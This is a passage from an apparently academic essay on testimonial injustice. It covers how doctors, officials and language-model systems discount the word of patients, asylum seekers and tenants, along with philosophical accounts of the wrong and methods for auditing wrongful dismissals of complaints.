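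This evidence is suggestive at best. Only one cloned voice represented each combination of accent and gender, so a peculiarity of one woman's voice could explain the result about Eastern European women. One model had an especially large gap between southern British and Eastern European speakers, but it also transcribed the Eastern European voices much less accurately, so the gap may come from errors in recognizing their speech. The best of the three models gave only four of the 879 poor answers.

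### Doubt in medical records

Medical records provide better evidence, because doctors sometimes write down whether they believe their patients. In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million notes from one American health system for phrases that cast doubt on a patient's sincerity, such as "claims" or "insists", or competence, such as "poor historian". Doctors use "poor historian" for someone who gives an unclear account of their illness.

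The odds that a note contained such a phrase were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients, after adjustment for age, insurance, mental illness, addiction and other differences. The odds were 50% higher for phrases about competence and 16% higher for phrases about sincerity. This fits the earlier point that people find it easier to call someone confused than a liar.

Phrases that express doubt about the patient are rare, appearing in 0.8% of notes. An increase of 29% takes the rate from about 7 notes in 1,000 to about 9. But patients accumulate notes, and later doctors read them. In the study's raw counts, there were 61 notes with such phrases per 1,000 white patients and 106 per 1,000 Black patients. Part of that gap comes from differences in health and in the departments patients visited, which the adjusted 29% figure is meant to exclude.

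The study found that the pattern varied among minority groups. Notes about Hispanic patients contained doubting phrases about as often as notes about white patients, and notes about Asian patients contained them less often. Doctors were less likely to describe Black patients as seeking drugs. Beach and colleagues suspect that doctors know this stereotype and avoid it.

Nobody checked whether the patients were right, so the study does not directly show that the doubt was unwarranted. Beach and colleagues accept that a doctor may have good reason to record doubt about a particular patient. They also point out that a patient may be labelled a "poor historian" because the doctor asked poor questions. The label would still be bad for the patient, since it follows her even when the doctor is at fault.

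*A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"* discusses critics who think researchers are too quick to see prejudice when doctors disregard what patients say. Doctors often do so deliberately, because much of it is irrelevant. One doctor gives the example of a patient whose elbow hurts when she eats lettuce. The critics have a point about irrelevance, since a doctor can fully believe her and still leave the elbow pain out of the diagnosis. But the objection is weaker against the findings about notes, because "claims" and "poor historian" concern the patient's credibility rather than the symptom's relevance.

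How often a study finds doubt depends heavily on which phrases it counts. In *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024), Lee, Aysola and colleagues also counted routine words such as "reports" and "denies", and found doubt in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes. The odds were 21% higher for Black patients. This result points the same way as the first but is weaker evidence of disbelief, because most doctors write "denies chest pain" without meaning to question the patient.

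The evidence about women is less consistent. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the racial gap differed between men and women. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, an analysis of 1.8 million critical care notes, found that doctors focused more on emotion when they wrote about women, but a doctor can write about a patient's emotions without doubting her.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the gender changed, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. A council's choice of model could therefore determine whether women are disadvantaged. Both models date from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

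### What models do with a doubting note

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a language model reads a note by a doctor who doubted the patient. They wrote neutral notes about four invented patients, with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then changed some of the wording. For example, they changed "Still has 10/10 pain" to say that the patient was "insisting" his pain was still a 10. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose a treatment.

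All nine tended to choose less treatment after reading the altered notes, and changing a single sentence was enough to have a significant effect. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment more than blame or insults did. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition that no laboratory test can confirm. As with opioid risk scores, the doctor's tone seems to have mattered most when there was little evidence besides the patient's word.

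The patient's stated race, gender and age made far less difference than the wording of the notes. But a model that ignores stated race can still treat Black patients worse if their notes contain more expressions of doubt. An auditor who only changed "Black" to "white" in a note would miss this.

The experiment used invented notes, and some of the changes to them may have altered the facts as well as the tone. "Poor effort" in a movement test, for instance, is a different observation from movement "limited by discomfort", and a careful doctor might respond to it differently. The experiment also covers only notes that a model reads while making a decision, so it does not show whether a model trained on such notes would doubt the same patients when given neutral notes.

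### Psychiatric diagnosis

People with a psychiatric diagnosis often say that others disbelieve them about matters unrelated to it. A woman quoted in *It's not in my head*, a study of people with mental health and substance use conditions, broke her tailbone and was called a liar. It took her two years to convince doctors, and she eventually had surgery. Researchers use the term diagnostic overshadowing for doctors attributing a physical symptom to a psychiatric diagnosis. It is a form of bias attribution because doctors use the diagnosis to explain away the report.

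Some people describe the same experience outside medicine. In *Although I'm mentally ill*, one participant recalls never feeling they had a chance with the youth welfare office or the court once their diagnosis came out. Medical records can spread the problem. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* describes a patient who disagreed with her file's description of her suicide attempt as "impulsive". Later staff would read the file and might never hear her objection.

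These accounts show how the discount works, but not how common it is, because people who felt disbelieved may have been more willing to take part. The evidence about police is mixed. *Attitudes of the police towards individuals with a known psychiatric diagnosis* found that officers did not consider people with a diagnosis less credible, contrary to its hypothesis. However, officers' attitudes in a study may differ from how they act when someone reports a crime. *Mental health and routine police work*, a review of research, found very little data on victims with mental health problems. It cites one British study in which such victims had more bad experiences of reporting crimes than good ones.

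Language models express stigma about mental illness. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) asked models questions such as whether they would work closely with a person described in a short story. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer about alcohol dependence 43% of the time, and a large Llama model did so 79% of the time. Most models showed less stigma towards depression. These models are old, and being unwilling to work with someone is not the same as disbelieving them. Still, an office should be wary of asking a similar model how reliable someone with a mental illness sounds.

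*Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), a newer study, raises a problem for people with no diagnosis. It examined the reasoning that models wrote before answering, including their reasoning about a person with ordinary daily troubles. Most models treated some of these troubles as symptoms, though Claude Opus 4.5 did this far less than the others. The models were asked to act as therapists, which probably encouraged them to look for illness. A model told to handle housing complaints might not do this, but one told to look out for vulnerable tenants could.

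Contrary to the general pattern, a psychiatric history raised a patient's priority more often than it lowered it in two models. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues had models decide how urgently children in an emergency department needed care, then added one fact to each case. When that fact was a psychiatric diagnosis and a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, one small model rated 14% of cases as more urgent and 2% as less urgent. A version trained on triage cases rated 5% as more urgent and 3% as less urgent. The models may have treated the history as an extra medical risk, so they could give a patient priority without believing her any more.

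### Benefit claimants

The harm automated systems have done to benefit claimants is well documented in cases such as RoboDebt and the Dutch childcare scandal. Much less is known about whether officials or software give claimants less credibility than they would give other people who said the same thing. RoboDebt provides no evidence either way, because its averaging treated everyone with the same income alike.

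The burden can be high even without an extra credibility deficit. An Australian claimant who reported income every fortnight made 26 statements a year that a system could wrongly dispute, while someone who files an annual tax return makes one. If a system wrongly disputed one statement in 1,000, it would make about 26 errors a year per 1,000 claimants and one per 1,000 taxpayers. The claimants would probably also need the money sooner.

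### The presumption of dishonesty

Research on asylum seekers describes in more detail how officials come to disbelieve people who ask the state for something. It concerns human officials, so its implications for software have to be worked out separately.

*Presumption of dishonesty* (2025) examines how Dutch immigration officers assess gay and lesbian applicants. The officers expect applicants to describe a journey towards self-acceptance that includes feelings such as shame and guilt. The article traces this expectation to Western stereotypes. A man who never felt ashamed of being gay may therefore seem to be lying. But officers may also disbelieve a man who tells the story they expect, which the article attributes to a prejudice that asylum seekers are needy people who invent claims for personal gain. An officer who trusts an applicant less after either kind of story makes the same mistake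 as an office that treats both denial and admission as signs of bias.

The expected story could easily carry over into software. An office might list the signs of a genuine account in its instructions to a language model, or train a program on past decisions in which officers looked for those signs. The suspicion of needy people would carry over only if the instructions or past decisions contained it. A program that simply compared each account with the expected story would at least favor applicants who matched it, which some officers apparently do not, but it would still fail the man who never felt ashamed.

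### Compound injustice

Asylum seekers may also lose credibility because they do make mistakes. Puddifoot and Sandelind, in *Knowing your past*, review evidence that trauma and severe stress disorganise memory. In one study of 193 asylum seekers, those with post-traumatic stress disorder had about three times the odds of memory problems. A 15-year-old boy remembered blood on his foot but not how he had been injured. A 75-year-old woman placed several events at about the same time, though they had happened years apart.

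The asylum system can cause some of this stress through detention, poor housing, separation from family and long waits for a decision. When officials then treat the resulting errors as lies, they add a second injustice to the first, which Puddifoot and Sandelind call compound injustice. They argue that people usually remember the core of a traumatic event well but confuse the details around it, so a wrong date is a poor reason to reject the whole account. The UN's refugee agency reported in 2006 that British caseworkers had often done this.

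A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose an official thinks an applicant is 70% likely to be telling the truth, and then finds an error in her dates. If 50% of truthful applicants and 60% of dishonest ones make such errors, the official's estimate should fall only to 66%. If the official assumes that just 10% of truthful applicants make such errors, the estimate falls to 28%. The applicant has a credibility deficit of 38 percentage points because the official underestimates how often truthful people misremember dates.

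Puddifoot and Sandelind argue that even an unprejudiced caseworker can take part in an epistemic injustice if her employer should have trained her to interpret errors in applicants' accounts but did not. This is broader than testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, and it places the fault with the institution, which can correct it. However, the caseworker may not know which parts of an account are the core. Some of the asylum seekers in the 193-person study had lost memories completely, and a dishonest applicant can also attribute gaps to trauma.

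Software could make this problem worse by checking accounts more thoroughly. An account with 40 dated details contains 780 pairs to compare. A caseworker will check a few of them, while a program can check them all and report every mismatch. A long list will look damning to a caseworker who hasn't been told how many mismatches a truthful account normally contains. But an office could add that information to the program once and have it appear beside every list, which may be easier than retraining every caseworker.

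Puddifoot and Sandelind suggest that something similar may happen in the welfare system, where poverty and debt cause stress and claimants then have to give an account of their past. This is plausible, particularly when an office asks about payslips from years ago, but they provide no data on claimants.

### People who stop complaining

People who expect to be disbelieved may not complain at all, as in testimonial smothering. *It's not in my head* reports that being dismissed made it harder for people to seek help again. One participant found seeing a new doctor very stressful, especially one who already had the patient's notes. Because an office's records leave out people who don't complain, the worst-treated group can look well treated.

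If half of the 800 people in the second group keep quiet and the office still wrongly dismisses 15% of the complaints it gets, wrongful dismissals fall from 120 to 60. Those who still complain may also have the best proof, in which case the rate might fall to 5%.

| | Well-founded complaints received | Wrongly dismissed | People left without a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 |
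| Second group, everyone complains | 800 | 120 (15%) | 120 |
| Second group, half keep quiet | 400 | 60 (15%) | 460 |
| Second group, only those with the best proof complain | 400 | 20 (5%) | 420 |

In the last row, the office wrongly dismisses the same number of people from each group, but at half the rate for the second group. Although 21 times as many people in the second group as in the first have been left without a remedy, an auditor who had only the complaints would conclude that the office favoured the second group.

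People also stay silent for other reasons, such as a lack of time, so a low number of complaints from a group does not prove that its members expect to be disbelieved.

### Where software is more even-handed

Software sometimes adds less doubt than people do. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied software that drafts medical notes from recorded conversations. They compared 66,297 sections of its drafts with the versions clinicians signed. At least one listed stigmatising term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed some of these terms but added more, including "apparently" 853 times and, occasionally, "unreliable" and "poor historian".

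The list is crude, since about a third of the matches in the drafts were the word "control", which is often harmless in a medical note. "Apparently" is more telling because it directly casts doubt on what the patient said. VeriPol, too, flagged fewer true reports than the two expert officers. But the drafting software only had to write down a conversation, so the result does not show that it would be as neutral if an office asked it to judge the patient.

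In the triage study, race had little effect on the ratings of the model that Aljohani and colleagues had trained on emergency cases. Its rating changed in 4.3% of cases when they added that the child was Black and in 4.8% when they added that the child was white, compared with 19% and 16% before this training. Other models were far less stable, and neither size nor medical training reliably helped. One large medical model changed its rating 41% of the time when the researchers added a fact of any kind, including facts about advantaged patients, which makes it unreliable for everyone, whether or not it is biased against a particular group.

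Even the steady model may not be fair. It was trained partly on nurses' ratings, and Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which such ratings differed by race, language and insurance. If nurses underrated some children's pain, the model could have learned to do the same from other details in the notes, and adding the word "Black" would not reveal that bias.

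## Whether a system can commit an epistemic injustice

Suppose the tenant writes, "caretaker come in my flat on the 4th, nobody asked me." A language model that sorts the housing office's complaints marks the message "confused", and the office closes it, even though the caretaker did come in. When someone later gives the model the same facts in standard English, it marks them "clear".

The tenant has suffered a credibility deficit because of a writing style associated with class or race. But Fricker's definition of the central case also requires "identity prejudice in the hearer", and the hearer here is a program. It may have no beliefs at all, including about people who write like the tenant.

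Whether a system can commit an epistemic injustice may depend more on whether it can be at fault than on whether it has beliefs. Fricker thinks stereotypes can affect how hearers judge a speaker even when the hearers reject those stereotypes, because stereotypes belong to a shared social imagination. A model trained on a large amount of human writing could pick up the same associations without believing them. But Fricker counts giving a speaker too little credibility as a testimonial injustice only if there is something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement. We can expect people to watch for their own prejudices and blame those who never try, but it makes little sense to blame a model.

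### Designers and users

Perhaps people commit the injustice and the program only carries it out. If the office's manager thinks people on the tenant's estate are muddle-headed, and writes this into the model's instructions, the manager's prejudice causes the tenant's credibility deficit just as it would if the manager had told a clerk the same thing. An official who reads the label and accepts it because he shares the prejudice is also at fault. Fricker's account covers both the manager and the official unchanged.

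A developer who never tested a model on dialect seems to have made a careless but unprejudiced error, which Fricker does not count as testimonial injustice. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, adds that developers often cannot work out why a model has acquired a bias, so their own prejudices cannot explain every case.

If someone shows the manager both versions of the complaint and the manager keeps using the model, the error is no longer innocent. It may still not be prejudice, since the office may have no money for a better model. One test is whether the office would have acted sooner if the error had affected tenants who write like the manager. If so, prejudice explains why the credibility deficit continues, even if it does not explain how it began.

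### The institution

In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that an institution can be racist even if none of its members is racist in private, because people take on commitments along with a role. Her example is a music society administrator who works loyally for the society's future, although as a local resident he would not mind if it folded, because its rehearsals fill all the parking spaces. Similarly, a police officer with no racist views of his own may go along with his colleagues' racist jokes and stereotypes once he is in uniform. Members of the Black Police Association told the Stephen Lawrence inquiry that black officers conformed to this culture much as white officers did.

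A housing office could pass a dismissive culture on to software. Suppose its staff have long joked about the "gibberish" they get from the estate's tenants, and a developer trains a model on several thousand messages that the staff have sorted. The staff may wish the tenants no harm, but the model will learn to sort messages as they did.

An office that buys a finished model has no such culture to pass on. Its case is closer to another of Fricker's examples, a height requirement for a job. The requirement excludes more people from some ethnic groups than from others, whatever the employer thinks of them. Fricker mentions such procedures but sets them aside to focus on shared attitudes.

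Other philosophers put less weight on attitudes. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, Anderson (2012) argues that individual virtue matters, but that we also need to ask what would make whole systems for gathering and assessing testimony just. She distinguishes transactional injustices, which happen in particular exchanges between people, from structural ones, which occur at the level of institutions or society. Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* that Anderson thinks some of these harms need a collective remedy.

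*Epistemic Injustice and Algorithmic Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (Byrnes and Spear, 2023) summarises a related argument about health care by the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd. Carel and Kidd blame the prevailing concept of health more than bad doctors. That concept defines illness in scientific terms that most patients cannot fully understand, so what patients say seems to count for little. A housing office may have a similar concept of a proper complaint, as one that is in standard English, gives events in order and cites the lease. Staff or software applying that concept will judge a tenant whose complaint does not fit it to be confused, even if nobody looks down on her.

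*Institutional testimonial injustice and asylum claims* (Blomfield, 2026) identifies five ways asylum systems can institutionalise testimonial injustice. In an earlier talk about the British Home Office, Blomfield named workplace culture, performance targets and institutional credibility markers as three features of its system that produce such injustices. The housing office could have all three. The "confused" label is a credibility marker, and a target can make officials depend on it. An official who must close 20 complaints a day cannot spend an hour on each. If the label lets him close one in two minutes, he has a reason not to ask whether the label is right.

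Fricker has partly accepted this development. Her abstract for a keynote in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* programme describes how the concept has expanded, following Anderson, to include structural testimonial injustice. But according to Blomfield, Fricker still insists that the interpersonal form is primary and that the structural form can only be pre-emptive, as when nobody asks a person for testimony. Blomfield disagrees, and the tenant's case supports Blomfield's view. The office invited, received and graded the tenant's complaint, so if she suffered an injustice without meeting a prejudiced person, it was structural but not pre-emptive.

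Attributing the injustice to the institution also assigns responsibility to a party that can act on it. The classifier cannot be held responsible for its labels, and the developer may never hear of the tenant. The office chose the model, decided what would happen to complaints marked "confused", and can check them.

### Injustice without prejudice

An epistemic injustice may not require prejudice. Fricker's own concept of hermeneutical injustice is a precedent, since it arises from a missing concept, for which no particular person is to blame. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, defines epistemic injustice very broadly, as anything that wrongs someone in their capacity as a knower. By that definition, the tenant seems to have suffered an epistemic injustice, regardless of how the program worked or what anyone was thinking.

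This definition doesn't settle when a mistake wrongs someone. Suppose the model had marked the message "confused" because of incidental wording, such as "the 4th" instead of "4 May". The tenant would be ignored just the same, but people of every class and dialect would run the same risk. In the audit of consumer complaints, incidental wording like this affected decisions more than social style did. If the tenant suffers an injustice in this case, so does everyone who loses credibility through an error, and no human or program avoids such errors entirely. A structural account therefore must connect the error to the person's social position, or identify a further failing, such as giving her no way to contest it.

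An account without a prejudiced hearer still involves people. Mollema sorts injustices into interpersonal ones, between two knowers, and systemic ones, between two classes of knowers. If the model is not a knower, it cannot be a party to either kind, so the injustice would have to be between tenants who write in dialect and the people who built or use the model.

### Theories of algorithmic epistemic injustice

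*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) credits Byrnes and Spear with the term "algorithmic epistemic injustice". Philosophers who write about it disagree over what the software does wrong.

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, emphasise opacity and the lack of any way to correct a mistake. They define an epistemic injustice as incorrectly reducing someone's standing as a knower, or credibility as a witness, because of their marginal or subordinate social position. In one of their cases, the authorities refused a prisoner parole on the basis of a wrong score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Kay and colleagues recount that he remained in prison even after giving the people in charge evidence for his case.

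Symons and Alvarado begin with prisoners and racial minorities but argue that the same thing can happen to university staff, or to anyone subordinate to an organisation that uses such systems. Nearly everyone who complains to a public body is in that position. Being subordinate explains why this tenant could do so little about the model marking her down, but not why it marked her down rather than her neighbour.

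Byrnes and Spear argue that medical software strengthens the doctor's position against the patient's. A patient already has to contend with the doctor's authority, and now also with the authority that people tend to give automated systems, which makes it "two against one". They do not oppose medical software in general and expect it to do well at tasks such as analysing images. They worry about its use for broad judgements on a patient's care, and about hospitals assuming that it has solved the problem when nobody has time to check. Their argument is a prediction, and they do not measure how much credibility patients lose.

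Kay and colleagues also think the injustice depends on people giving the algorithm too much credibility. On this view, the label "confused" does the tenant no injustice if an official reads her message and overrules the label. If the office automatically closes complaints labelled "confused", no official trusts the label in her case, but the office trusted all such labels when it set the rule.

They are mainly interested in generative AI, which produces statements of its own and so can act as a speaker. They distinguish four kinds of injustice:

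- A model can amplify prejudices in its training data.
- People can use a model to fabricate prejudiced material.
- A model can lack the concepts to understand someone's experience.
- Unequal access to a model can leave some people with less information than others.

Their opening example involves complaints but no software. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a polluted river, residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling water, and the authorities repeatedly dismissed them. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead. A chatbot trained mostly on official statements could have repeated the dismissal to every resident who asked about the water.

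Miragoli finds the fault in the way machine learning works. Such systems tend to treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is common, which Miragoli calls epistemic conformism. *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice* acknowledges that this tendency is neutral in itself, since it could screen out neo-Nazis as easily as climate scientists. It harms minorities because the text used to train models comes disproportionately from richer white men. In an invented example, an asylum seeker named Negasi tells the truth, but an automated system rejects his claim because it cannot interpret his account properly and has absorbed the prejudice that black people are more likely to deceive.

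Miragoli calls what happens to Negasi testimonial spurning, to distinguish it from Dotson's testimonial quieting. In quieting, the hearer does not recognise the speaker as telling them anything. The system does recognise Negasi's application as an application, but unjustly denies him what the application should have obtained for him. The tenant was also spurned, because the housing office's model filed her message as a complaint and then discounted it. Filing the message as spam would have been close to quieting.

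The concept may be too broad. Another of Miragoli's examples is a black woman refused a loan by a biased system. The bank might believe every word of her application and still refuse her because of her postcode. That would be a serious wrong, but it would not involve doubting what she said. Miragoli's explanation also doesn't fully fit the tenant's case. Current models can easily interpret her message, and the studies of dialect suggest that they go wrong by associating her dialect with bad qualities. Prejudice in the training text therefore probably matters more in her case than the rarity of the dialect.

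Mollema's taxonomy brings many of these concepts together and adds "generative hermeneutical erasure", the gradual loss of non-Western ways of understanding the world as language models spread a single worldview. Its entry on epistemic domination is more useful for complaints. This is the philosopher Keith Harris's term for one party's control over the evidence that another can get. It fits the Post Office well, which withheld information about Horizon's faults from the people it prosecuted.

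These theories would lead to different conclusions if the office explained its labels and let people appeal against them. If the tenant appealed and won a month later, that would meet much of Symons and Alvarado's concern. Miragoli's would remain, because the model would still mark down messages in dialect. Miragoli seems to be right about this, since a neighbour who wrote in standard English would not have needed to appeal.

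### When the discount is accurate

An office could defend its discount as accurate. Suppose complaints from the tenant's estate are well-founded less often than complaints from elsewhere. A score that reflects this difference gives each complainant the credibility that the evidence warrants, which is what Fricker asks of a hearer. The tenant then suffers no credibility deficit, and so apparently no testimonial injustice.

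One reply is that the figures may reflect earlier disbelief. Suppose 60% of complaints are well-founded, both on the estate and elsewhere. Investigators confirm 90% of the well-founded complaints from elsewhere but only 60% of those from the estate, because they give up sooner there. The office therefore upholds 54% of complaints from elsewhere and 36% from the estate. A program trained on its records will reproduce these rates accurately but underestimate how many of the tenants' complaints are well-founded. This is a good reason to distrust such figures, but it does not apply if the figures are sound.

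Suppose, then, that careful investigation has shown 50% of complaints from the estate to be well-founded, and 60% of those from elsewhere. A group average is still weak evidence about one person. If a complaint gives details that are ten times as likely in a true report as in a false one, its probability rises to 91% if it comes from the estate and 94% if it comes from elsewhere, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to about three. An office that stops at the average when the message contains evidence like this gives the tenant a credibility deficit, however accurate the average is. The average is still useful when there is no such evidence, and 50% would then be the right estimate for her complaint.

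Accurate estimates can also lead to a very uneven policy. If the office investigates only complaints that are at least 55% likely to be true, and judges that likelihood only by the average for where a complaint comes from, it will investigate every complaint from elsewhere and none from the estate. It will wrongly dismiss the half of the estate's complaints that are well founded.

Some philosophers hold that we need more evidence to disbelieve someone when being wrong would be morally worse, a view known as moral encroachment. This view can apply even if the figures are sound. If an investigation costs an office £60 and a wrongly dismissed tenant loses £300, dismissing a complaint does more harm on average than investigating it whenever the complaint is more than 20% likely to be true. If the tenant stands to lose £3,000, the threshold falls to 2%. Complaints from the estate are 50% likely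 to be true, which is far above both thresholds.

This calculation concerns what the office should do, so one can accept it without accepting moral encroachment. An official could think the complaint 50% likely to be true and send an investigator anyway. Moral encroachment is the stronger claim that, when so much is at stake for the tenant, the official needs more evidence to be justified in believing she is confused than would be needed in a trivial matter. Critics answer that evidence alone should settle what we believe. If they are right, an office that ignores the stakes may treat the tenant badly but does not commit an epistemic injustice. High stakes for the caretaker do not cancel out the tenant's. They are a reason to require more evidence before finding against him, and an investigation may provide it.

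Figures can also be sound but imprecise. Pettigrew supposes that Cal's evidence permits any confidence between 80% and 90% in a stranger's directions, and that he always chooses 81% for women and 89% for men. Cal wrongs the women, even though he gives nobody less credibility than the evidence allows. Similarly, if an office investigated 100 complaints from each of two estates and upheld 55 from each, the true share of valid complaints for either could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Setting the program to 47% for one estate and 63% for the other would fit the data but be plainly unfair. Some philosophers deny that evidence ever permits a range and would say that both estates should get 55%. The estate at 47% would then have an ordinary credibility deficit, so it is treated unfairly on either view.

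Finally, a group may be less reliable because of an earlier injustice. Concept Cartography's *structural testimonial injustice*, a page of research notes, quotes Anderson's example of unequal access to education, which gives some people fewer chances to take full part in giving and assessing knowledge. If poor schooling makes the estate's complaints less accurate, the discount may be correct even though the tenants are victims of an injustice. But that injustice began in the schools, and the office can at most avoid adding to it.

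### What the wrong consists in

Pettigrew finds it puzzling that the speaker is the one wronged. When Elspeth gives Cal directions and he disbelieves her out of bigotry, she knows as much as she did before, while he misses a useful truth. His disbelief could even benefit her, as it would if he had come to Glasgow to murder her partner.

Fricker explains the wrong by saying that the hearer treats the speaker as a mere source of information. Pettigrew's second objection is that how reliable you think someone is has nothing to do with whether you treat her as a partner in finding things out. A man writing a family history may believe everything his grandmother tells him but never share his findings with her, because he assumes that a working-class woman without a degree would not be interested. He treats her as a mere source without doubting her word. Cal, by contrast, thinks Elspeth the mountaineer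 is better at directions than he is. That is hardly treating her as less than a full subject, yet he still wrongs her.

If a program can treat people as mere sources, it presumably treats everyone that way, including those whose complaints it marks "clear". Fricker's explanation would then be an objection to any use of software to read complaints, and would not identify anything especially wrong with the tenant's label.

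Gaile Pohlhaus argues instead that the hearer recognises the speaker as a subject only as far as she fits the hearer's own view of the world. Greenleaf, for example, trusted Ripley with his money, so believing Marge would mean admitting that he was a poor judge of character. Pettigrew accepts that this may fit Greenleaf and the jury in Tom Robinson's case, but not Cal, who has no stake in where the station is. A classifier has no view of itself to protect either, but an institution might. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of people using Horizon's figures, and believing the next sub-postmaster would have cast doubt on those prosecutions. Pohlhaus's account may explain the Post Office's conduct better than it explains a classifier's sorting error.

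Disbelief might also wrong people by exposing them to an unacceptable risk of harm, as a driver wrongs a passenger by going 90 miles an hour on a country road even if they arrive safely. This explanation suits software because it requires no attitude towards anyone. One of Pettigrew's counterexamples is a man in a maximum-security prison who disbelieves the women guards but has almost no power to harm them. This counterexample does not apply to a complaints office, which has considerable power over tenants. But Pettigrew also objects that misreading any evidence can create the same risk. If the office misread the electronic lock's log, the tenant would be in just as much danger of losing her case, so the risk does not explain what is distinctive about discounting her word.

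Pettigrew prefers an account adapted from Rachel Fraser's work on aesthetic injustice. On this account, justice requires citizens to meet as equals, and social hierarchies prevent this. The hierarchy that places men above women consists partly of assumptions, such as that women are worse at science or finding their way. A hearer who relies on such an assumption treats the speaker as an inferior. Pettigrew adds that the treatment must be unwarranted to be unjust, because some people, such as those who profit from trafficking women, have earned their low standing.

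The mountaineer is a difficulty for this account too, since Cal does not treat her as his inferior. Pettigrew answers that some hierarchies are statistical, ranking one group below another on average while allowing that many individuals are exceptions. People judge by the average when they know little about a speaker, so an audience with this prejudice will believe an unknown woman scientist less readily than an unknown man. When Cal relies on the same prejudice, he helps keep other men and women from meeting as equals, even if he and Elspeth can.

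Pettigrew does not discuss software, but the account fits a scoring system well. A complaints office knows little about most of the people who write to it, and a model that marks down complaints written in dialect ranks those people by group. The office acts on the model's labels, which depend on an assumption hidden in its weights, so the assumption guides the office's conduct even if nobody there knows about it. The account also distinguishes the tenant's case from one in which her complaint is marked down by accident because of how she wrote the date, since that accident does not rank any group below another.

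Pettigrew takes the jury's prejudice to be about what black men do, so the account implies that the wrong done to Tom Robinson, one of Fricker's main examples, was ethical rather than epistemic. The same distinction applies to software. A model that rejected the tenant's story because it associated her estate with theft, and so classified her as someone trying to get a free lock, would show a prejudice about her morals. But marking her "confused" judges her competence as a witness, which clearly falls within Pettigrew's concept.

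### When the complainant loses nothing

Suppose the office marks the tenant's complaint "confused" and closes it, but replaces every lock in the building that week for other reasons, so she gets what she asked for. Pettigrew's account still counts this as a wrong, as it does when the police officer sends help despite disbelieving the woman. Symons and Alvarado agree that epistemic harm can occur without any other loss, and even alongside a benefit, as when someone helps a person because he wrongly believes she cannot help herself. Almagro Holgado and colleagues, in *Is testimonial injustice epistemic?*, similarly argue that the injustice remains epistemic when the victim overcomes the credibility deficit.

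On Miragoli's account, a person is spurned when she fails to obtain what her words should have obtained. The tenant got the lock, so she was probably not spurned. One could reply that she got it because of the maintenance schedule, not her complaint. But if all that matters is whether she got the lock, then on Miragoli's account she has no grievance about the label.

Symons and Alvarado, following Fricker, observe that indignation is often the first sign of an epistemic injustice. The tenant cannot feel indignant about a label she has never seen, but she may still have a grievance. In Pettigrew's comparison, a person has a grievance about a partner's infidelity even if they never discover it.

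The hardest case is a label that nobody uses. If the program labelled the tenant's message "confused" and the office deleted the label the same day, before any person or other program used it, it is difficult to say who treated her as an inferior. But if the label stays in her file and lowers the priority of her next complaint, the office has begun to treat her as a less reliable witness, even though the new lock makes her first complaint look successful.

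## Finding and correcting unwarranted discounting

Offices seldom investigate complaints they have dismissed, so their records rarely show whether a dismissal was a mistake. Suppose a housing office's program dismisses 10,000 complaints in a year and passes the rest to investigators. The office can work out how many of the investigated complaints were well-founded, but it knows nothing about the other 10,000 except that the program rejected them.

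Appeals provide little evidence of how many dismissals were wrong. If 200 of 10,000 people whose complaints were dismissed appeal and 80 win, the office can't infer that 40% of its dismissals were wrong, or that only 0.8% were, because people who appeal may have better evidence or more time than those who don't. A matched-guise test can show that wording changes decisions, but not how many of the dismissed complaints were true.

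### Re-examining a random sample

The office can instead pick 400 of the 10,000 dismissals at random and investigate them properly. Suppose 60 prove well-founded, which is 15%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The program has therefore wrongly dismissed about 1,500 complaints, and the true number probably lies between 1,150 and 1,850. The margin depends mainly on the size of the sample, so an office with 100,000 dismissals would also need to check only about 400 for the same precision.

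The false dismissal rate may be much higher than 15%, because it is a share of well-founded complaints, whereas the 15% is a share of dismissals. If investigators upheld 3,500 of the complaints that reached them and missed no well-founded ones, there were about 5,000 well-founded complaints altogether, and the program dismissed about 1,500 of them, or 30%.

Investigators who re-examine the sample need evidence from outside the complaint, such as the caretaker's rota. Rereading the message would show only whether a second reader reaches the same result as the program, and both may be biased against the same dialect. The investigators also should not see the program's decision. Even then, they will miss some true complaints. If they can confirm only 60% of the true complaints, the 60 they confirmed imply about 100 in the sample and 2,500 among all the dismissals.

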